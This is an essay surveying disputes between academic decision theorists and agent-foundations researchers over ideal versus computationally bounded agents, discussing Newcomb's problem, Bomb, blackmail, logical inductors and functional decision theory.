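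This equilibrium is fragile because the program defects against a copy of itself that has one extra space in its code. Critch's programs look for proofs about each other, so they can cooperate even when their code differs. There is also an equilibrium in which both players submit programs that always defect, and Tennenholtz's definition doesn't specify which equilibrium they should choose.

### Improvement over many decisions

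Demski doubts that any standard for single decisions will work for an agent who isn't logically omniscient. Even if she has sensible probabilities, she may not yet have learned how to act on them. So he thinks a theory should require only that she improve over time, as logical inductors and boundedly rational inductive agents do.

A critic replied that people could tell that cats pursue goals long before they knew that cats had evolved. Cats learn a little, but they don't live forever or converge on ideal behaviour. He therefore wanted to understand an agent making one decision before studying the processes that produce agents. Demski agreed that some problems are easier to study this way and that long-run results are little help with finite problems. This is a considerable concession because people make only finitely many decisions.

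Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher in agent foundations, made a broader criticism in the comments on Finnveden's *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019). She thinks both MIRI and academic philosophers wrongly assume that learning a model of the world is separate from deciding what to do with it. For example, they start with a causal graph and ask which decision rule to apply. Kosoy argues that a kind of model is meaningful only together with a method for learning such models, so one should ask how the agent came to believe that the predictor is reliable.

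An agent that has to learn from experience how to choose in Newcomb's problem needs to face it repeatedly. Kosoy claims that any reinforcement learning algorithm will then settle on taking one box, because doing so gets it the million. The algorithm learns that taking one box "causes" the million to be there, although there is no physical causation.

This holds if the predictor is right about each act, including the ones the agent tries at random. But if it forecasts only her usual behaviour, her random trials will show that taking both boxes pays $1,000 more, as in Garrabrant's example with the $5 and $10 bills. If the predictor instead learns from her past choices, taking one box causes it to fill the opaque box in later rounds, so a causal decision theorist who cares about those rounds can also recommend one-boxing. The repeated problem therefore isn't a clear test of what to do in a one-time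 problem.

Kosoy's approach also handles a repeated version of XOR blackmail, the problem with the termites and the letter. The agent uses incomplete models, which make no prediction about some events, and judges each model by the payoff it guarantees. Suppose termites appear in 10% of rounds and cost $1,000,000. In one model, their frequency is 10% whatever the agent does, so she can limit her average loss to $100,000 by refusing to pay. In another, there are no termites whenever she receives a letter and pays. Both models fit everything she observes, but the second doesn't predict whether a letter will come, so it can't guarantee that she will lose less than $1,000,000. She therefore relies on the first model and refuses to pay.

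Counterfactual mugging is harder, because the agent could not learn from any observation that the predictor's payment depends on what she would have done if the coin had landed differently. Kosoy would let agents observe this effect by making commitments that the predictor can see. Demski worried that an agent might make foolish commitments before she had learned much, and Kosoy answered that commitments should expire after a finite time.

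They also disagreed about an agent who cares very little about the future. Suppose the predictor forecasts that she will repeat her last choice, and a reward in the next round is worth less than a thousandth as much to her as one now. She prefers an extra $1,000 today to a million next time. Kosoy said the agent should take both boxes, since that is what she prefers. Demski replied that if the predictor could study her code before the first round, an agent who predictably took one box would be richer in that round. The agent's impatience therefore doesn't explain why she should take both. Kosoy's proposal changes how agents form their models, but it doesn't settle the old question of whether to evaluate an act or the disposition behind it.

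### Good programs and rational acts

Bounded optimality and program equilibrium, like FDT, evaluate the procedure that produces an act. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem examines programs, even a causal decision theorist would install one that takes one box, because installing it affects the prediction. Similarly, submitting a program in Tennenholtz's game affects what the other program does. Comparing programs in these cases doesn't require logical counterfactuals, because the designer really could install either one.

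FDT does need them, because it is meant to guide an agent whose program is already running. A causal decision theorist can agree that she has the best program and still think the act it produces is irrational.

An agent's limited computing power is sometimes a reason to judge her act by her program. When the player in the primality game declines to answer about a number that is prime, she wins a dollar less than she could have. But finding out that the number was prime would have cost her more than a dollar, so it seems wrong to call her irrational. In Newcomb's problem, however, she can easily see that both boxes together contain $1,000 more than the opaque box alone. If it is rational for her to leave the extra money, her limited computing power can't be the reason.

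## Are the idealizations principled or an oversight?

Decision theorists are well aware that no person or machine knows every logical truth. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* notes that philosophers disagree about whether, and how far, such limits should shape their theories. Those who defend ideal theories have mostly written about belief, but most of their arguments also apply to choice.

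### A standard to approximate

One defence of the idealizations is that people can get closer to an ideal even if they never reach it. Daoust, in *The Comparison Problem for Approximating Epistemic Ideals*, credits David Christensen (2007) with an early version of this idea. Staffel (2018), in *Unsettled Thoughts*, argues that less irrational probabilities are generally more accurate and better at guiding action. Jackson's review of the book, *Settling the Unsettled*, explains that Staffel thinks rationality is like learning a language, where every bit of progress helps, rather than competing for a dream job, where the runner-up gets nothing.

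It matters how one approaches the ideal. Suppose it rains on 70% of days like tomorrow, and a forecaster gives a probability of 0.7 to rain and 0.5 to no rain. She notices that the two should add up to 1 but can't tell which is wrong. Her error in the table is the sum of the squared differences between each probability and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false).

| Rain, no rain | Error if it rains | Error if it doesn't | Average error |
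|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.5 (now) | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Lowering both probabilities by 0.1 reduces her error whether or not it rains. Lowering only her probability of rain makes her coherent but increases her average error. Before that change, she overpays by 20 cents for a $1 ticket on no rain but prices a ticket on rain correctly. Afterwards, she also sells tickets on rain for 50 cents when they are worth 70, so someone who knows the climate can make an average of 40 cents from her instead of 20.

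The example is consistent with Staffel's result, which Konek describes in *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value* as a guarantee that *some* small step towards coherence will help. But the forecaster has to know which step to take. Staffel (2017) also showed, in *Should I Pretend I'm Perfect?*, that following ideal rules doesn't always lead to the best outcomes for non-ideal agents.

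Logical truths are harder for this defence. If the 87,653rd digit of pi is even, the ideal probability that it is even is 1. Someone who assigns 0.97 for no reason is then much closer to the ideal than someone who assigns 0.5 because she hasn't checked. Jackson reports Staffel's discussion of a similar case, in which two logic students encounter an unfamiliar tautology. One gives it a probability of 0.5, and the other is certain of it without a proof. Staffel suggests that the first student holds her probability rationally even though it is wrong, while the second has the right probability but doesn't hold it rationally. Jackson objects that this requires everyone's evidence to fully support every tautology, including those they could never work out.

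Staffel also says that her theory is meant for evaluating thinkers, not for guiding how they change their beliefs. So even if she is right about the students, her theory offers little help to someone who has to bet on the digit.

Daoust raises a different problem. To measure how far someone is from the ideal, we must compare her with an ideal agent who has the same relevant knowledge. But someone may know that she makes mistakes in logic, and sensibly rely on experts for that reason. No ideal agent could know that she herself makes such mistakes, so there is nobody to compare this person with. Daoust concludes that approximation can justify ideals in some situations but not all.

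### Separating belief from choice

Idealizing can also let a theorist study one thing at a time. Weirich (2018), in *Change in the Decision Sciences*, compares decision theory with the physics of gases. Boyle's law, P₁V₁ = P₂V₂, relates a gas's pressure to its volume at a constant temperature. The combined gas law, P₁V₁/T₁ = P₂V₂/T₂, allows the temperature to change. Increasing the volume still tends to lower the pressure, so the effect described by Boyle's law is real. Weirich writes that the idealizations in a well-constructed model don't change the effect that the model is meant to isolate.

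In his simplest model of choice, an agent knows exactly what each option would lead to and chooses the best. He then makes her uncertain, so she has to use expected utility. Next, he limits how many considerations she can weigh without effort. She can cope by ignoring whatever her choice can't affect, because it adds the same amount to the value of every option. If the past is worth 50 to her and the consequences of two acts are worth 7 and 4, she can compare 7 with 4 instead of 57 with 54.

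This shortcut works because Weirich assumes causal decision theory (CDT). An agent who follows evidential decision theory (EDT) can't always ignore the past, since her act may be evidence about it, as in Newcomb's problem. So how easily one can relax an idealization may depend on which decision theory one has already accepted.

On this defence, decision theory is about what to do given one's beliefs, and a theory of belief can deal with uncertainty about a digit of pi. If that theory gives a probability of one half, the decision theorist can multiply it by the prize. This works for a simple bet, although the usual representation theorems don't cover an agent with incoherent probabilities. It doesn't work when the belief is about the agent's own choice. In the five-and-ten problem, what the program has proved about the $10 is true only because it takes the $5, so we can't settle what it should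 believe before settling what it should do.

### Norms that nobody can follow

Jennifer Carr's *Why Ideal Epistemology?* (2022) defends ideal norms even though people can't satisfy them. On her account, a person ought to do whatever she does in the best possibilities that remain once certain circumstances are held fixed. For example, Kerry ought to return her library books by six o'clock. But given that it is 5:40 and she is an hour away, she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. Both statements are true because the second holds more circumstances fixed. Similarly, one could say that an agent ought to be certain about the digit of pi, and also that, given that she hasn't computed it, she ought to assign probability one half.

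Carr gives priority to the ideal norm because any choice of which limits to hold fixed is partly arbitrary. We usually excuse people for calculating slowly or forgetting things, but we criticize them for being overconfident. Yet all these failings are common, and people can reduce them all with effort. Ideal norms avoid this problem because they make no allowance for cognitive limits.

Carr doesn't think limited agents should always get as close to the ideal as possible. In one of her examples, Fictional Lagrange goes straight from the axioms of arithmetic to the theorem that every whole number is the sum of four squares. The inference is valid, so an ideal agent may make it, but most people would call it a lucky guess. Carr suggests that people who can't check every inference need to agree on a small set of rules to trust each other. Many sets are equally good, so the choice among them is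 a convention.

Carr considers the economist Amartya Sen's objection to ideal theories of politics, which is that we can compare two options without knowing the ideal, just as a hiker can compare two mountains without knowing which is the world's tallest. Carr answers that only ideal theory can reveal the fundamental nature of good belief. This may be a good reason to study ideal agents, but comparisons like the hiker's still don't require an ideal.

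The abstract of a talk for the University of Oxford's *DPhil Seminar* (2025) makes a different objection, that Carr's reasoning applies equally well to ideal models of learners with limited computing power. Logical inductors seem to be an example, because the standard they meet is demanding but computable. Carr could reply that considering only efficiently computable traders is a convention, and Garrabrant and colleagues do allow other definitions of efficiency. But the convention is fairly natural, since a program that counts as efficient on one ordinary kind of computer generally counts as efficient on the others.

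In *Belief First*, Huber argues that because "ought" implies "can", the norms of belief concern agents without computational limits. This defense of ideal theory answers the complaint that nobody can obey the norms, but it gives people no advice.

### Convenience

The most modest defence is that the assumptions make the theory easier to work with. Colyvan (2013), in *Idealisations in normative models*, argues that many so-called norms of rationality are idealizations "invoked to make life easier", like the assumption in physics that fluids are incompressible. Yap (2014), in *Idealization, epistemic logic, and epistemology*, compares agents who know every tautology with frictionless planes, which are suitable for studying some phenomena but not others.

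The defence that logical omniscience is a simplification, like ignoring friction, seems the most reasonable, but it justifies the least. Ignoring friction is sensible when calculating how a puck slides across ice, but not when designing a car's brakes. If logical omniscience is similar, its success in problems about insurance or investment is no reason to expect it to work in problems about predictors and copies.

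### What the idealizations leave out

Researchers in agent foundations object that the idealizations remove the facts they most want to study, namely that physical processes compute an agent's choices and that others can predict those choices. Academic philosophers include predictors in their problems, but usually don't specify how the predictors work. This matters for functional decision theory (FDT), which recommends one choice if the predictor models the agent's procedure and another if the predictor looks only at her eye colour. An ideal agent also already has every proof, so the problem of an agent who can simulate her predictor doesn't arise for her.

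The objection is less convincing for the five-and-ten problem, which only gets worse when the program has more time to search for proofs.

Demski claims more broadly that other decision theories only hide the problem of logical counterfactuals, because every theory must deal with logical uncertainty somehow. Any physical agent does have to deal with logical uncertainty, but this doesn't always require logical counterfactuals. Suppose a CDT agent has the code of a deterministic predictor but no time to run it. Whether the opaque box is full is then a logical fact, to which she might assign a probability of 0.3. She can use that probability in the usual CDT calculation, which favors taking both boxes, without supposing that the fact is different. Demski has a stronger case against EDT, because an EDT agent who can prove that she won't perform an act still has to evaluate it.

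### Relaxing the idealizations

One way to test an idealization is to relax it and see whether the advice changes. If the advice hardly changes, the idealization is harmless for that problem. This is close to Weirich's standard for a well-constructed model. *Robustness and the Distinctive Properties of Epistemic Ideals* (2026), a reply to Carr, similarly argues that anyone who wants robust norms must confirm that the results of ideal theory also hold in other contexts. The test has to relax the idealization by a realistic amount, since real agents fall far short of omniscience.

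Suppose a ticket pays $1 if it rains, an ideal agent would give rain a probability of p, and a limited agent's estimate differs from p by d. The two agents act differently only if the ticket's price lies between their probabilities. The price is then within d dollars of what the ticket is worth, so the limited agent's mistake costs her at most d dollars on average. If p is 0.7 and her estimate is 0.65, she will still buy the ticket at 60 cents. She will refuse it at 67 cents, which costs her 3 cents on average. The idealization is harmless as long as her estimates are reasonably good.

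Relaxing logical omniscience does not change what CDT or FDT recommends in Newcomb's problem. CDT recommends taking both boxes because it calculates that doing so is worth $1,000 more, whatever the probability that the opaque box is full. FDT recommends taking one box, but with or without logical omniscience it relies on logical counterfactuals that nobody has satisfactorily defined.

For EDT, self-knowledge matters most. As Eells argued, an agent takes both boxes if she already knows everything about herself that the predictor used. Suppose the predictor noticed something she missed. If this makes the opaque box 0.2 percentage points more likely to be full given one-boxing than given two-boxing, she prefers one box by $1,000. If she knows nothing about her own tendencies, the gap might be 98 percentage points, in which case she prefers one box by $979,000. Limited computing power can cause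 such ignorance, because an agent who can't run her own program in advance may not know what she will choose.

Demski gave a similar condition in the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* (2021), a conversation that included researchers from MIRI and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He said that an EDT agent will learn to take both boxes if the predictor predicts her act no better than she does, and one box if it predicts better. He also said that a CDT agent who had to learn about causes from experience would take one box against a perfect predictor, because no experiment could show that her choice doesn't affect what is in the boxes. He acknowledged that this relies on potentially contentious assumptions.

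The idealization fails the test for a bet on a digit of pi. Suppose a ticket that pays $1 if the digit is even costs 60 cents. An ideal agent knows the digit, so she buys the ticket only if the digit is even. A limited agent who assigns probability one half to each possibility refuses it. If a computer could calculate the digit for 10 cents, the limited agent should pay, because she would then have a 50% chance of gaining 40 cents on the ticket. As in Savage's case of the remote digit, the calculation is worth nothing to an ideal agent, so a theory that describes only ideal agents can't recommend the limited agent's best option.

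### Did decision theorists overlook the problem?

Logical omniscience was not an oversight. Savage discussed it in the 1950s, and from 1967 on, Hacking, Garber, Gaifman and others proposed theories of agents who lack it.

But their work seems to have had little influence on the debate about Newcomb's problem. When philosophers in that debate considered non-ideal agents, they mostly asked what the agents knew about themselves. Eells's argument, for example, requires that an agent know her own beliefs and desires, and Lewis replied that some agents don't. Gaifman wrote about both logical ignorance and the circularity of predicting one's own choice, but the two subjects remained largely separate. This is an impression from prominent works, and a systematic survey might find exceptions. If it is right, philosophers knowingly adopted the idealization but rarely checked what happens in Newcomb's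 problem without it. This is partly excusable, because the usual CDT and EDT calculations don't depend on whether the agent knows every logical truth.

In the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Garrabrant made a different criticism of academic decision theorists. He said that most of them "haven't really considered" the view that an agent is an algorithm instead of a physical object. He distinguished three questions on which decision theories differ:

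- whether the agent identifies with her algorithm or her physical self
- whether she evaluates her options causally or evidentially
- whether she uses all her current information or an earlier prior

Garrabrant thought the main paper on FDT was mostly about the first question. Demski wanted to divide that question further, because an agent might think she controls one body's act, the acts of every instance of her program, or a whole policy.

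Garrabrant may be right about most decision theorists, but some had considered closely related views. Before FDT existed, Gauthier and Fisher proposed evaluating dispositions instead of acts, and Binmore treated players as computing machines in the 1980s. Schwarz considered FDT in detail and rejected it, so even if he is mistaken, he didn't overlook it.

Garrabrant doesn't reject ideal theory either. He said that EDT is "obviously philosophically correct" in the way that Bayesianism is, and that CDT gives the same answers in ideal conditions. But embedded agents are never in ideal conditions, and he thinks CDT is better at getting the right answer despite an agent's strange beliefs. He also said he partly holds that an updateless form of EDT, in which the agent identifies with her algorithm, is correct for ideal reasoners, but that a limited reasoner who naively pretends to be ideal is heading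 for catastrophe.

Demski called this "Scott's Paradox", after Garrabrant, and expected it to disappear once researchers had better concepts. He thought embedded agents should be able to get sound advice from a true ideal. His example of an ideal that real agents could meet was the logical inductor, which has theoretical guarantees and could run on a large but finite computer.

Carr's account suggests that the situation may not be paradoxical. What Kerry ought to do given that she is late differs from what she ought to do otherwise, and an agent's limits could make the same kind of difference. But Carr would also doubt that there is a single correct standard for limited agents, because someone has to choose which limits to hold fixed. Demski's hope therefore depends on finding a standard that doesn't require such an arbitrary choice.

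### The idealizations of agent foundations

Agent foundations research also relies on idealizations. Some of its models search through every possible proof or consult oracles that no computer could implement, and the guarantees for logical inductors hold only in the long run. Its researchers defend these assumptions much as academics defend theirs. Soares and Fallenstein, for example, used Shannon's ideal method for chess to make the case.

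The exact copy in the prisoner's dilemma is another idealization that we can test by relaxing. Let q be the probability that the other player makes the same choice as the agent, whether she cooperates or defects. With the usual payoffs, an EDT agent values her options as follows.

Cooperating: 2q

Defecting: 3(1 − q) + q = 3 − 2q

She cooperates if q is above 0.75. For an exact copy q is 1, so she cooperates, but for anyone else she has to estimate q.

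Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy asked how one could make such an estimate even in principle. For example, if you vote for a candidate, how many votes does the candidate get beyond your own? Demski suggested asking how strongly your decision correlates with other people's, and how much that correlation changes if you ignore some of what you know. He called this last step ad hoc. He thought the answer would rarely affect how someone should vote, because very few people take such arguments seriously, but he suspected that this reasoning might underestimate the effect.

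## How much of the disagreement the difference in agents explains

Academic philosophers mostly study ideal agents, while researchers in agent foundations mostly study embedded ones, and this difference may explain why they disagree. If it does, three other things should be true.

1. The disputes should fade once both sides agree on which kind of agent they are discussing.
2. Researchers who all study embedded agents should largely agree with one another.
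3. Philosophers' objections to functional decision theory (FDT) should depend on the agent's knowing every logical truth, and so should fail for a bounded agent.

The objections are the easiest to check, because philosophers have published them in some detail.

### Bomb

MacAskill's most striking objection in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* is a case called Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes it. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor, who is wrong once in a trillion trillion times, forecast the agent's choice by running a simulation of her. The predictor would put a bomb in Left if she forecast Right, and leave Left empty if she forecast Left. She left a note saying that she forecast Right. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor.

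CDT and EDT recommend Right. FDT recommends Left, because if the agent's procedure output "Left", the simulation would have output it too, and there would almost certainly be no bomb. MacAskill says FDT's recommendation violates Guaranteed Payoffs, his principle that an agent who is certain what state the world is in, and certain what each act would get her, should choose the act with the highest utility. He thinks any plausible decision theory has to respect this principle.

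Demski replied in the comments that FDT's advice is best by the probabilities that define the problem. Suppose burning to death is as bad for the agent as losing D dollars. Before the prediction, a policy of taking Left even after reading such a note has an expected cost of

D / 10²⁴

and a policy of taking Right costs almost exactly $100. Left is therefore the better policy unless D is more than 10²⁶, or a hundred trillion trillion dollars. Demski compares someone who complains about the bomb to a gambler who took a bet at excellent odds, lost, and now calls the bet irrational. He also thinks nobody should pose a decision problem without specifying how agents come to face it.

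MacAskill had already objected to judging acts by earlier probabilities. Suppose someone expects to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, tries both, and finds that she prefers hummus. MacAskill says that by her earlier probabilities, she should still choose avocado. Demski answers that a policy can depend on what she learns, and that "choose whichever I turn out to like" is better by her earlier probabilities than "always choose avocado". This answers the sandwich example, but it gives MacAskill no reason to accept the same standard in Bomb, where it requires the agent to burn.

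Neither side's argument depends on how much logic the agent knows. She only has to read a note and compare death with losing $100, so MacAskill's objection applies equally to an agent who knows very little logic. Demski's defence also works for an ideal agent because, as he points out, it needs no "exotic counterfactuals". One can describe the problem in Savage's framework, or as a game for one player, and choose the best policy in the ordinary way. He and MacAskill disagree about whether to use the probabilities she had before or after reading the note. Logical impossibility arises only if the predictor is perfect, since an agent who would take Left could then never find the bomb.

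Wei Dai found a further complication in the agent's values. If the simulated agent sees an empty Left box, she takes it, so a real agent who sees a bomb knows that the predictor made a mistake. UDT then lets her take Right. If the simulated agent sees a bomb, the real agent can't tell which of the two she is. Someone who cares only about herself would still take Right, because her choice makes no difference to her if she is the simulation. UDT can't give this answer because it assigns utilities to whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me". Dai suspected that this kind of selfishness partly explained why MacAskill's case was persuasive.

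### Blackmail and other objections

Schwarz gives a less exotic example in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Someone has done something that would ruin her if it became public, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. He is extremely good, though not perfect, at predicting who will pay. She is certain she will never be in a similar situation again. FDT tells her to refuse, because if she were the kind of person who refuses, he probably wouldn't have blackmailed her. Schwarz calls this "insane", because she is already being blackmailed and so avoiding blackmail isn't one of her options.

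A defender of FDT answered that the blackmail victim might be hypothetical, since the blackmail would almost certainly never happen to someone who refuses. Schwarz replied that the victim can be sure that she is real, and that nothing she does could make her hypothetical. A bounded agent can be as sure of this as an ideal agent, and can compare losing a dollar with being ruined just as easily.

MacAskill also argues that FDT takes both boxes in most realistic versions of Newcomb's problem. For example, a predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. FDT would presumably ignore this correlation, as it ignores correlations with eye colour. MacAskill thinks this removes much of the motivation for FDT, since the appeal of one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor works. Demski is not sure that an agent should take one box against such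 a crude predictor, and the agent's computing power is again irrelevant to that question.

MacAskill argues that there is no fact about which program a physical process runs until someone interprets it. He imagines a foreign calculator that works like ours, except that it shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one. If the minus sign means "negative" in that country, the two calculators run different algorithms. If it means "positive", they run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. If he is right, what FDT recommends is also a matter of interpretation. This objection applies only to agents that are physical systems, so in this case a philosopher is objecting to FDT by treating the agent as embedded.

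Schwarz's objection that FDT's suppositions make an agent's probabilities incoherent is more serious for an ideal agent, who is coherent by definition, than for a bounded one, whose probabilities were never fully coherent.

### The exchange of summer 2026

These arguments resurfaced in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, an essay that the blogger Bentham's Bulldog posted on 29 June 2026. He writes that the number of academic decision theorists who accept FDT is "literally zero". He originally counted Levinstein as an exception but corrected this.

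The essay gives a case like Bomb. Everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor wakes you only if it forecasts that, thirty years later, you will painfully cut off your leg for no benefit. Its forecasts are 99.9% accurate, and waking up is very good for you. According to the essay, FDT tells you to cut off your leg, although you have been awake for thirty years and will stay awake either way. As with Bomb, a better mathematician would face the same choice.

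The essay's main objection is that FDT makes no definite recommendations. A predictor's simulation will rarely be an exact copy of the agent's program, so FDT needs a rule for how the simulation's output would differ if the program's output did. The blogger argues that if the rule is ordinary conditional probability, FDT becomes an updateless version of EDT. It would then recommend taking one box even if the predictor had only checked for a gene correlated with one-boxing, which is the sort of correlation FDT is supposed to ignore.

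One commenter proposed a test that relies on the agent being bounded. Two programs count as the same, for the purposes of a decision, if learning one's output helps the agent work out the other's. By this test, the calculator with reversed signs is the same as ours. The commenter acknowledged that the test works only for programs that are hard enough to run for such a shortcut to be useful. An agent who knows every logical truth already knows both outputs, so learning one can never help her. The difference between the agents matters here, because a bounded agent might have a way to recognize her own algorithm that an ideal agent lacks. The test would still need refining, since learning one output might help a little with many unrelated programs.

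### Divisions within agent foundations

People who study embedded agents also disagree about whether to use conditional probability. Soares has said that his group chose the name FDT instead of UDT partly because Dai doesn't endorse FDT's use of causal-style graphs to reason about impossible outputs. Soares recalled that this was also one reason Dai declined to coauthor the main FDT paper.

Dai still prefers to condition on what the agent's program outputs, as in his original UDT. He finds this simpler and more elegant than FDT's graphs, and knows of no compelling argument for them. He accepts that his own approach has unresolved problems, and is happy for others to investigate FDT's approach.

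This is much the same dispute as the one between CDT and EDT, but about outputs instead of acts. Both sides think of the agent as a program that other programs can model, and both allow her to be uncertain about logic. So their disagreement can't come from the kind of agent they have in mind. Researchers who agree that an agent should be updateless also disagree about which prior she should use, as Wyeth found in his week of discussions.

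Researchers in agent foundations agree more about verdicts. Hardly any of them defend defecting against an exact copy, or taking both boxes when the predictor has run the agent's program. Thinking about programs may have led them to reject these choices, but people who find two-boxing obviously right may also be less likely to take up the subject. The researchers' agreement alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

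### Disagreement about ideal agents

CDT and EDT were both developed as theories of ideal agents, and their supporters have disagreed about Newcomb's problem for decades. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports that neither one-boxing nor two-boxing had a majority in the latest PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, from 2020. The table shows the percentage of respondents who accepted or leaned towards each answer. The overall figures come from PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, and those for decision theorists come from *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a post on LessWrong.

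| Group | Respondents | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All philosophers | 1,071 | 31% | 39% |
| Decision theorists | 48 | 21% | 73% |

About 31% of all the philosophers gave some other response. The table leaves out another 714 who skipped the question or weren't familiar enough with it.

The second row gives the hypothesis a little support. If working with ideal agents leads people to take both boxes, specialists should do so more often than other philosophers, and they do. But EDT is also a theory of ideal agents, so the specialists may have found the causal arguments better. People who already favoured two-boxing may also have been more likely to specialize. And about ten of the 48 specialists chose one box, which a difference in agents can't easily explain if all the specialists work in the same tradition. Two-boxing seems to have become more popular among specialists since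 the 2009 survey, though that comparison relies on only 31 people in 2009 and 22 in 2020.

A theorist studying ideal conditions can also reach FDT's most controversial verdict. *Newcomb's Problem*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a collection of essays, describes the philosopher Preston Greene's "success-first" approach, which asks which decision theories would most effectively bring about what is ultimately valuable "under certain idealized conditions". When Greene applies this test to dispositions to choose, the resulting theory recommends taking one box even if both boxes are transparent.

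Agreeing on how to describe the agent settles some disputes. In Newcomb's problem, if the agent knows everything about herself that the predictor used, EDT usually recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does. But CDT and FDT still disagree in that case. They also disagree in the prisoner's dilemma against a copy, even though defenders of both theories already accept the same description of the agents as two identical, deterministic programs.

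### Do the two sides mean different things by "right"?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, separates two questions that people often conflate. The first is whether to evaluate choices causally or evidentially, and he thinks both philosophers and people around agent foundations are divided on it. The second is whether to be updateless, and he thinks much of that dispute is about language and about which questions are interesting. Someone building an AI system wants to know how it should make decisions, while a philosopher wants to know which act is right. Christiano said that hardly anyone who is clear about which question they are asking would recommend building a system that uses CDT, because CDT itself implies that doing so would have bad consequences.

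MacAskill similarly says FDT is "not playing the same game" as CDT and EDT. He takes CDT and EDT to be standards for judging acts, and says Yudkowsky and Soares mostly seem to be looking for the best procedure for an agent to follow. He suggests applying CDT to everything one might evaluate, including acts, characters and rules. This "global" CDT implies that defecting in the prisoner's dilemma is the right act, but that it may be better to be the sort of person who cooperates, for example because others can tell what sort of person one is. Bentham's Bulldog likewise insists that decision theory is about which acts are rational, not about which dispositions are useful or how to program an AI.

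This explains much of the dispute over Bomb and blackmail. People can agree that a reputation for never paying blackmailers would be useful and still disagree about what "rational" means once the demand has arrived.

But the two sides disagree about more than words. Demski thinks the best procedure should follow the best policy, which should perform the best acts. He argues that in many of these problems, CDT and EDT would recommend installing FDT for later use, whereas FDT would recommend keeping itself. He regards this as evidence against CDT and EDT, and carefully separating acts from procedures doesn't resolve this objection. MacAskill sees nothing wrong with a good disposition that leads to an irrational act.

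Philosophers also disagree about what to build. Schwarz writes that if he wanted to design a successful agent for a world like ours, he would use CDT and make the agent care about others. In his version of the prisoner's dilemma against a copy, each prisoner serves one year if both stay silent and five years if both confess. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other serves ten years. Suppose one prisoner cares about the copy's sentence as much as her own.

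| Total years for both | Copy stays silent | Copy confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 2 | 10 |
| Confess | 10 | 10 |

Staying silent is now never worse and sometimes better, so even a causal decision theorist recommends it. Similarly, an agent with enough pride to prefer ruin to paying will refuse a blackmailer under CDT. Schwarz accepts that his agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but thinks such situations almost never arise. His design might do worse than FDT in a world full of accurate predictors, but that disagreement is about what the world is like, not about what "right" means.

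### Algorithms and bodies

Sylvester Kollin explains the disagreement using Garrabrant's question of whether an agent identifies with her algorithm or her physical self. He thinks FDT assumes the first and CDT the second, so an FDT agent chooses among outputs and a CDT agent among physical acts. In the prisoner's dilemma against a copy, an FDT agent cooperates because she counts the copy as the same agent. Kollin concludes that comparing how much the two kinds of agent win can't show that FDT is better, because the two theories address different decision problems.

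Kollin argues that we should choose between views of agency by their accuracy, not by how much money they would earn us. He illustrates this with an invented "genetic decision theory", which treats everyone with the same genes as one agent. Identical twins who follow it cooperate and do better than twins who follow CDT, but nobody would take this as a reason to believe that twins are a single agent. A reader objected that the genetic view is mistaken because twins, unlike exact copies, can make different choices. Kollin agreed and said that this was his point.

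Kollin's explanation is close to the one this section began with, since people who study programs are more likely to think of an agent as a program. But it doesn't depend on whether the agent is logically omniscient or has limited computing power, because either kind of agent could identify with her algorithm or with her body.

The survey provides some evidence against any simple version of this explanation, though its samples of decision theorists are tiny. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* reports that 67% of the 18 decision theorists who answered a question about personal identity favoured a psychological view, compared with 44% of philosophers at similar departments. Only 8% of 12 decision theorists thought that replacing someone's brain with a digital emulation would kill her, compared with 54% of those philosophers. The post suggests that either the explanation is wrong or decision theorists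 haven't followed their views to their logical conclusion. But someone can also believe that she would survive as a program without believing that she controls every other copy of it.

### A theory of commitment

In July 2026, soon after the exchange about FDT, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong proposed giving up the claim that FDT is a theory of rational choice. The proposal uses a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds someone dying in the desert and will take her to the city only if he predicts that she will pay him $1,000 when they arrive, though nothing will force her to pay.

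Both sides agree that she should bind herself in advance to pay, if she can. The proposal is that she now commit, once and for all, to doing whatever it would have been best to commit to beforehand. She will then pay the driver, refuse the blackmailer and even take Left in Bomb, as an FDT agent would. Philosophers can still call these acts irrational, and "commitment theory" can be the study of which acts the commitment covers.

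This would remove much of the quarrel over the word "rational". It helps less with someone who faces the bomb without having made the commitment. Dai discussed such a person in the comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. She could say that taking Right is rational for her because she never bound herself and cares only about herself. Dai wasn't sure how to answer her, unless someone could show that such selfish values are mistaken. The proposal also leaves open how an agent should reason about others that are similar to it but not copies, so it still needs a theory of counterfactuals.

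Ideal and bounded agents have the same reason to commit before a coin toss or a drive through the desert. Their reasons differ only when the commitment concerns a logical fact, such as a digit of pi, because an ideal agent has always known it.

### Which disputes the hypothesis explains

The difference in agents best explains why the two communities study some different problems. Whether to pay in a counterfactual mugging that depends on a digit of pi, whether to simulate one's predictor, and when to stop thinking in a commitment race are questions only for a logically uncertain agent. Philosophers who assume logical omniscience have no reason to discuss them, and most have taken no side, so the two communities differ here mainly in subject matter.

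The difference in agents partly explains the disputes about how to evaluate acts that an agent won't perform. Incoherent probabilities are a worse problem for an ideal agent than for a bounded one, and a bounded agent may be able to recognize her own algorithm in ways an ideal agent can't. Limited computing power can also leave an EDT agent ignorant of what she will do, and so give her a reason to take one box. But ideal agents also need a way to evaluate acts they won't perform, and the charge that CDT wrongly separates the agent from her world applies to them too.

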